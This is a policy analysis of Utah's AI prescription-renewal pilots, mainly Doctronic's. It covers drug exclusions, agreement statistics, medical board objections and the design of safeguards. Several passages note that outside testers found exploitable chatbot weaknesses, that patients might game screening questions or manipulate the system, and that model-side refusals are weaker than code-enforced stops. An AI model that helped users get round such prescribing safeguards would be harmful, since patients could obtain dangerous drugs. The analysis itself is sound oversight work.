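A list that excludes controlled substances can still include drugs with related risks. The original list included a headache tablet that contains butalbital, a barbiturate sedative. Butalbital is in federal Schedule III, but the DEA has long exempted its combination with paracetamol and caffeine, so the tablet could be listed even though it can cause dependence and, in overdose, slow breathing. The state has since removed it.

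Loperamide, a diarrhoea drug on the list, is an opioid. Very little of it reaches the brain at normal doses, but people have taken huge amounts to get high or relieve withdrawal, and the effects on the heart have sometimes been fatal. A limit on renewals would do little to prevent this, since anyone can buy loperamide without a prescription.

The muscle relaxants baclofen and tizanidine are a more realistic concern. They can worsen sedation from opioids, so an AI renewal could raise the overdose risk for a patient who gets oxycodone from another doctor. The contract requires a check for drug interactions, which the AI performs. An enforcement layer could also search the pharmacy record for opioids and send patients who take them to a doctor.

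### Where the "hard stops" sit

Schedule B states that the system "explicitly excludes controlled substances", and the contract separately bars Doctronic from using its AI to renew any drug outside the list. If the company violates either clause, the state can end the agreement and resume enforcing its licensing rules. Neither clause describes software that would stop a prohibited prescription before it reached a pharmacy.

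An enforcement layer could apply the exclusion by rejecting every product not on the list. If the list were only part of the model's instructions, the exclusion would depend on the model refusing, and it would have the same weaknesses that models showed in the dosing tests. The contract permits either design.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy updated its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses in Doctronic's chatbot that a hostile user might exploit. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially reduce the likelihood of harm to "typical users" and said that "hard stops are in place to prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances".

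No public document appears to show where those stops are, what they check or who tested them. The contract, the FAQ and the office's May 2026 memo all exclude controlled drugs but do not describe how the software enforces the exclusion. The stops may work well, but the public has to rely on the state's assurance that they do.

The reference to typical users also does not cover people seeking opioids to misuse or sell. Becker's Hospital Review reports early concerns that people with addiction might manipulate the system.

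In Phase 1, a doctor approves each renewal and could stop an improper one, but in Phase 2 renewals no longer need a doctor's approval first. The federal two-factor signing rule is another safeguard, because a pharmacy should reject an oxycodone order without a valid signature even if Doctronic's own checks failed. The rule would not have covered the exempt butalbital tablet, and it works only if the AI cannot use a doctor's signing credentials.

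The state could settle the matter by saying whether the check runs outside the model, naming the people who can change the list, and reporting what happened when an independent tester submitted orders for prohibited drugs. It would not need to publish the company's code.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, the state released the first five months of results, all from Phase 1. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest too cautious.

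Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

The AI and the doctors therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests. A program that recommended every renewal would have matched the doctors on about 74%, assuming they would have renewed the prescriptions in the cases where they called the AI too cautious. The AI's agreement rate was high largely because most requests were suitable for renewal.

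Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The second review could not lower the original 91%, because it left out the renewals that the first doctor approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of those approvals to a second doctor.

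Neither doctor approved the remaining 3% of recommended renewals, or about 22 in every 1,000 requests, on the information available. At the same rate in Phase 3, the AI would send those 22 to the pharmacy, and a 5 to 10% sample would include one or two of them. Most may be harmless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company's analyses rated early disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

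Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number of cases. If it included 100 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the state has started an independent review.

### What agreement with doctors can show

Agreement with doctors shows that the AI usually reaches the decision a doctor would reach from the same information, but that information may be incomplete. If the chatbot does not ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor who reads its notes may also approve the blood thinner.

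The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It warned of automation bias, in which doctors trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A reviewer who sees "renew" before reading the case may not look as hard for a reason to refuse. Doctors could decide before seeing the AI's answer, and the state could then compare the two decisions.

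Doctors also disagree with each other, so even a perfect AI would not agree with them 100% of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, claims that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The comparison is useful, but the slides give no figures.

Wrongly approving rare dangerous requests hardly changes an agreement rate. Testing for these errors therefore requires prepared cases in which renewal would be dangerous, and a separate count of how many the AI approves.

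The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctors were approving every renewal at the time, so this result reflects the safety of the AI and doctors together more than that of the AI alone. The contract requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it learns about. A patient who bled after a renewal and went to another hospital might never appear in the reports.

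### The company's 500-case study

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. According to the company's proposal, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that company scientists wrote the paper and nobody had independently reviewed it.

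The AI and the clinician differed on the leading diagnosis in about 95 cases but on the treatment plan in only four. The researchers therefore counted the treatments as aligned in at least 91 cases where the diagnoses differed, which implies a generous definition of alignment. This can be reasonable, because two kinds of viral infection may both need rest and fluids, but it makes the 99.2% treatment agreement a weak measure of whether the AI understood the patient.

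The study also tested a different task from renewal, since urgent-care visits usually concern a new problem, while a renewal concerns a drug the patient may have taken for years. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah's Department of Commerce had described the figure as agreement on prescription recommendations. Doctors who reviewed real renewals in the pilot agreed with 91% of them.

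Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have required data on refills before the launch. A company could have produced that data safely by running the AI on old renewal requests without sending anything to a pharmacy.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The signatories said the state had told the board about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit at each refill, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

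The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said the board's role was only advisory and invited it to review the results and future proposals.

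The officials' answer is convincing for Phase 1, when patients had a doctor's review as well as the AI's questions. It doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when that review ends. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

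Public Citizen (2026) also argued that renewals are not a low-risk administrative task. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI medical services, attributes much of the opposition to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have a financial interest in renewals, as does Doctronic, which charged $4 for each one at launch, but whether a patient on a blood thinner needs an examination doesn't depend on either interest.

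At its 18 June meeting, the Utah Medical Board (2026) discussed a joint working group with the AI office. One member complained that the debate had begun with how to use AI in medicine, not whether to use it. The group now meets regularly and comments on proposals before the state approves them, but the board still cannot veto a pilot.

### The May 2026 memo

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, accepted several of the critics' points. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, along with the wider class of drugs that control heart rhythm. It also proposed new checks for drugs that would stay on the list:

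- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots: questions about bleeding, other drugs and planned procedures before every refill, with any "yes" sent to a doctor. The first fill would last 30 days, and the patient would see a doctor at about day 90, with further reviews twice a year. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before release.
- **Steroids such as prednisone**: no automatic renewal of short courses with a falling dose. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.
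- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug: a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

Ordinary code could enforce many of these rules by checking the date of a visit or blood test. If the date is missing or too old, the code can block the renewal whatever the model recommends. The bleeding questions offer weaker protection, since patients may forget a symptom or learn which answers get the drug. The memo does not specify whether code or the model should apply the checks.

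The office also considered requiring access to the patient's full health record. It acknowledged that Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient filled, while a health record may include test results, a doctor's decision to stop a drug, or a suspicion that the patient is selling it. But a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate in the memo. The office recommended asking patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but letting them decline both if they gave a reason.

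That compromise is defensible for blood pressure tablets, partly because Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of non-controlled drugs without a prescriber's approval. It would be inadequate for opioids, because the patients with the most to hide would be allowed to withhold the record.

The memo also proposed deleting Doctronic's statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting a damages cap that could be as low as $200 for claims about renewals.

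The late November 2026 version of the FAQ confirms that the state has removed flecainide and butalbital. It doesn't list the proposed checks for clot-preventing drugs, steroids and chlorthalidone among the contract changes, though the slides for the medical board mention clearer procedures for "certain drugs". Doctronic's public list still included flecainide in June.

### Mello's warning about widening scope

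Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* in March. She noted that there was limited evidence before launch and no plan for independent evaluation. TechTarget reports that she also warned of "scope creep", where a developer may be able to change an AI tool substantially after an organisation has adopted it, with less scrutiny than the original received.

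Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors called some escalations too cautious. A tuned model could also approve more of the dangerous requests, so the earlier results would no longer describe it. The AI office said it was not rushing to reduce the system's caution.

The contract also lets the office's director amend Schedule B in writing after consulting the licensing division. Schedule B contains the ban on controlled substances, so the state could lift its own ban without a legislative vote, though federal restrictions would remain.

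So far, the state has used its powers partly to tighten the pilot. It removed drugs, started an independent review and added Mello to its healthcare advisory group. Doctronic must also now complete 250 prescriptions in a medication group and get the office's approval before that group can leave Phase 1. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, the whole formulary would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Even if reviewers found no dangerous approvals among a group's 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

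### New pilots in October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's service, which renews non-controlled drugs for stable adults. Like Doctronic, it offers 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies, checks Surescripts and may not start a drug or change a dose. It also looks for gaps in treatment and signs that the patient is suicidal. At first, doctors review each refill before the patient gets it; later, they review refills afterwards.

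In Nolla Health's pilot, the AI can diagnose mild to moderate acne and start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports this move from renewals to first prescriptions. The third company, Expect Fitness, uses AI to plan pelvic floor exercises and does not prescribe drugs.

Nolla's limits are more specific than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy permits only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not order tablets that act throughout the body, including hormones and isotretinoin. The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

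Some of those stops depend on the AI's judgement. An identity check can establish a patient's age, but the AI assesses how severe the acne is. If it scores a severe case as moderate, a rule that blocks severe cases will let the prescription through. The consequences are limited because the permitted drugs are creams and gels. An opioid rule that relied on the AI's assessment of tolerance would have the same weakness, and an error could do far more harm.

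The state also sets clearer pass marks for some newer pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% after a second opinion would meet the first threshold.

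In Nolla's first phase, two independent Utah doctors approve every prescription. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. Counting missed stops separately is a good rule, but how much zero misses shows depends on how many patients should have triggered a stop. If only ten should have and the system caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Testers would need to add many prepared cases that should trigger a stop to get a useful estimate.

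Utah requires third-party evaluators to review new proposals, and independent firms will stress-test the safeguards of the newer pilots, according to the state's FAQ. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also reports the use of outside evaluators. Any future proposal for new prescriptions must include "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", which are much closer to an external limit than anything in Doctronic's contract. The state has not yet published a test of any pilot's hard stops.

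Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the new systems could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme. According to the state's slides, about 40 other proposals are awaiting evaluation.

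### The pilot's status and controlled drugs

Doctronic's first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026. In late November, the FAQ still said that the office would decide on any extension and that renewal was not automatic. The state does not appear to have announced that decision or a move to Phase 2. The Associated Press reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to begin fully automated refills soon. Doctronic was already advertising on its public list that it had authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop".

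Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add some diabetes and weight-loss drugs to the list once the system has proved safe. He did not mention opioids, and Utah has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far. The FAQ does not rule out including them later: "Nothing is excluded forever, but the evidence we require rises with the risk."

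Adding opioids to Doctronic's existing process would be dangerous even if every step worked. The contract does not require a PDMP search. A patient who had lost their tolerance could pass the identity check, photograph a genuine label from an old oxycodone bottle and receive the same dose as before.
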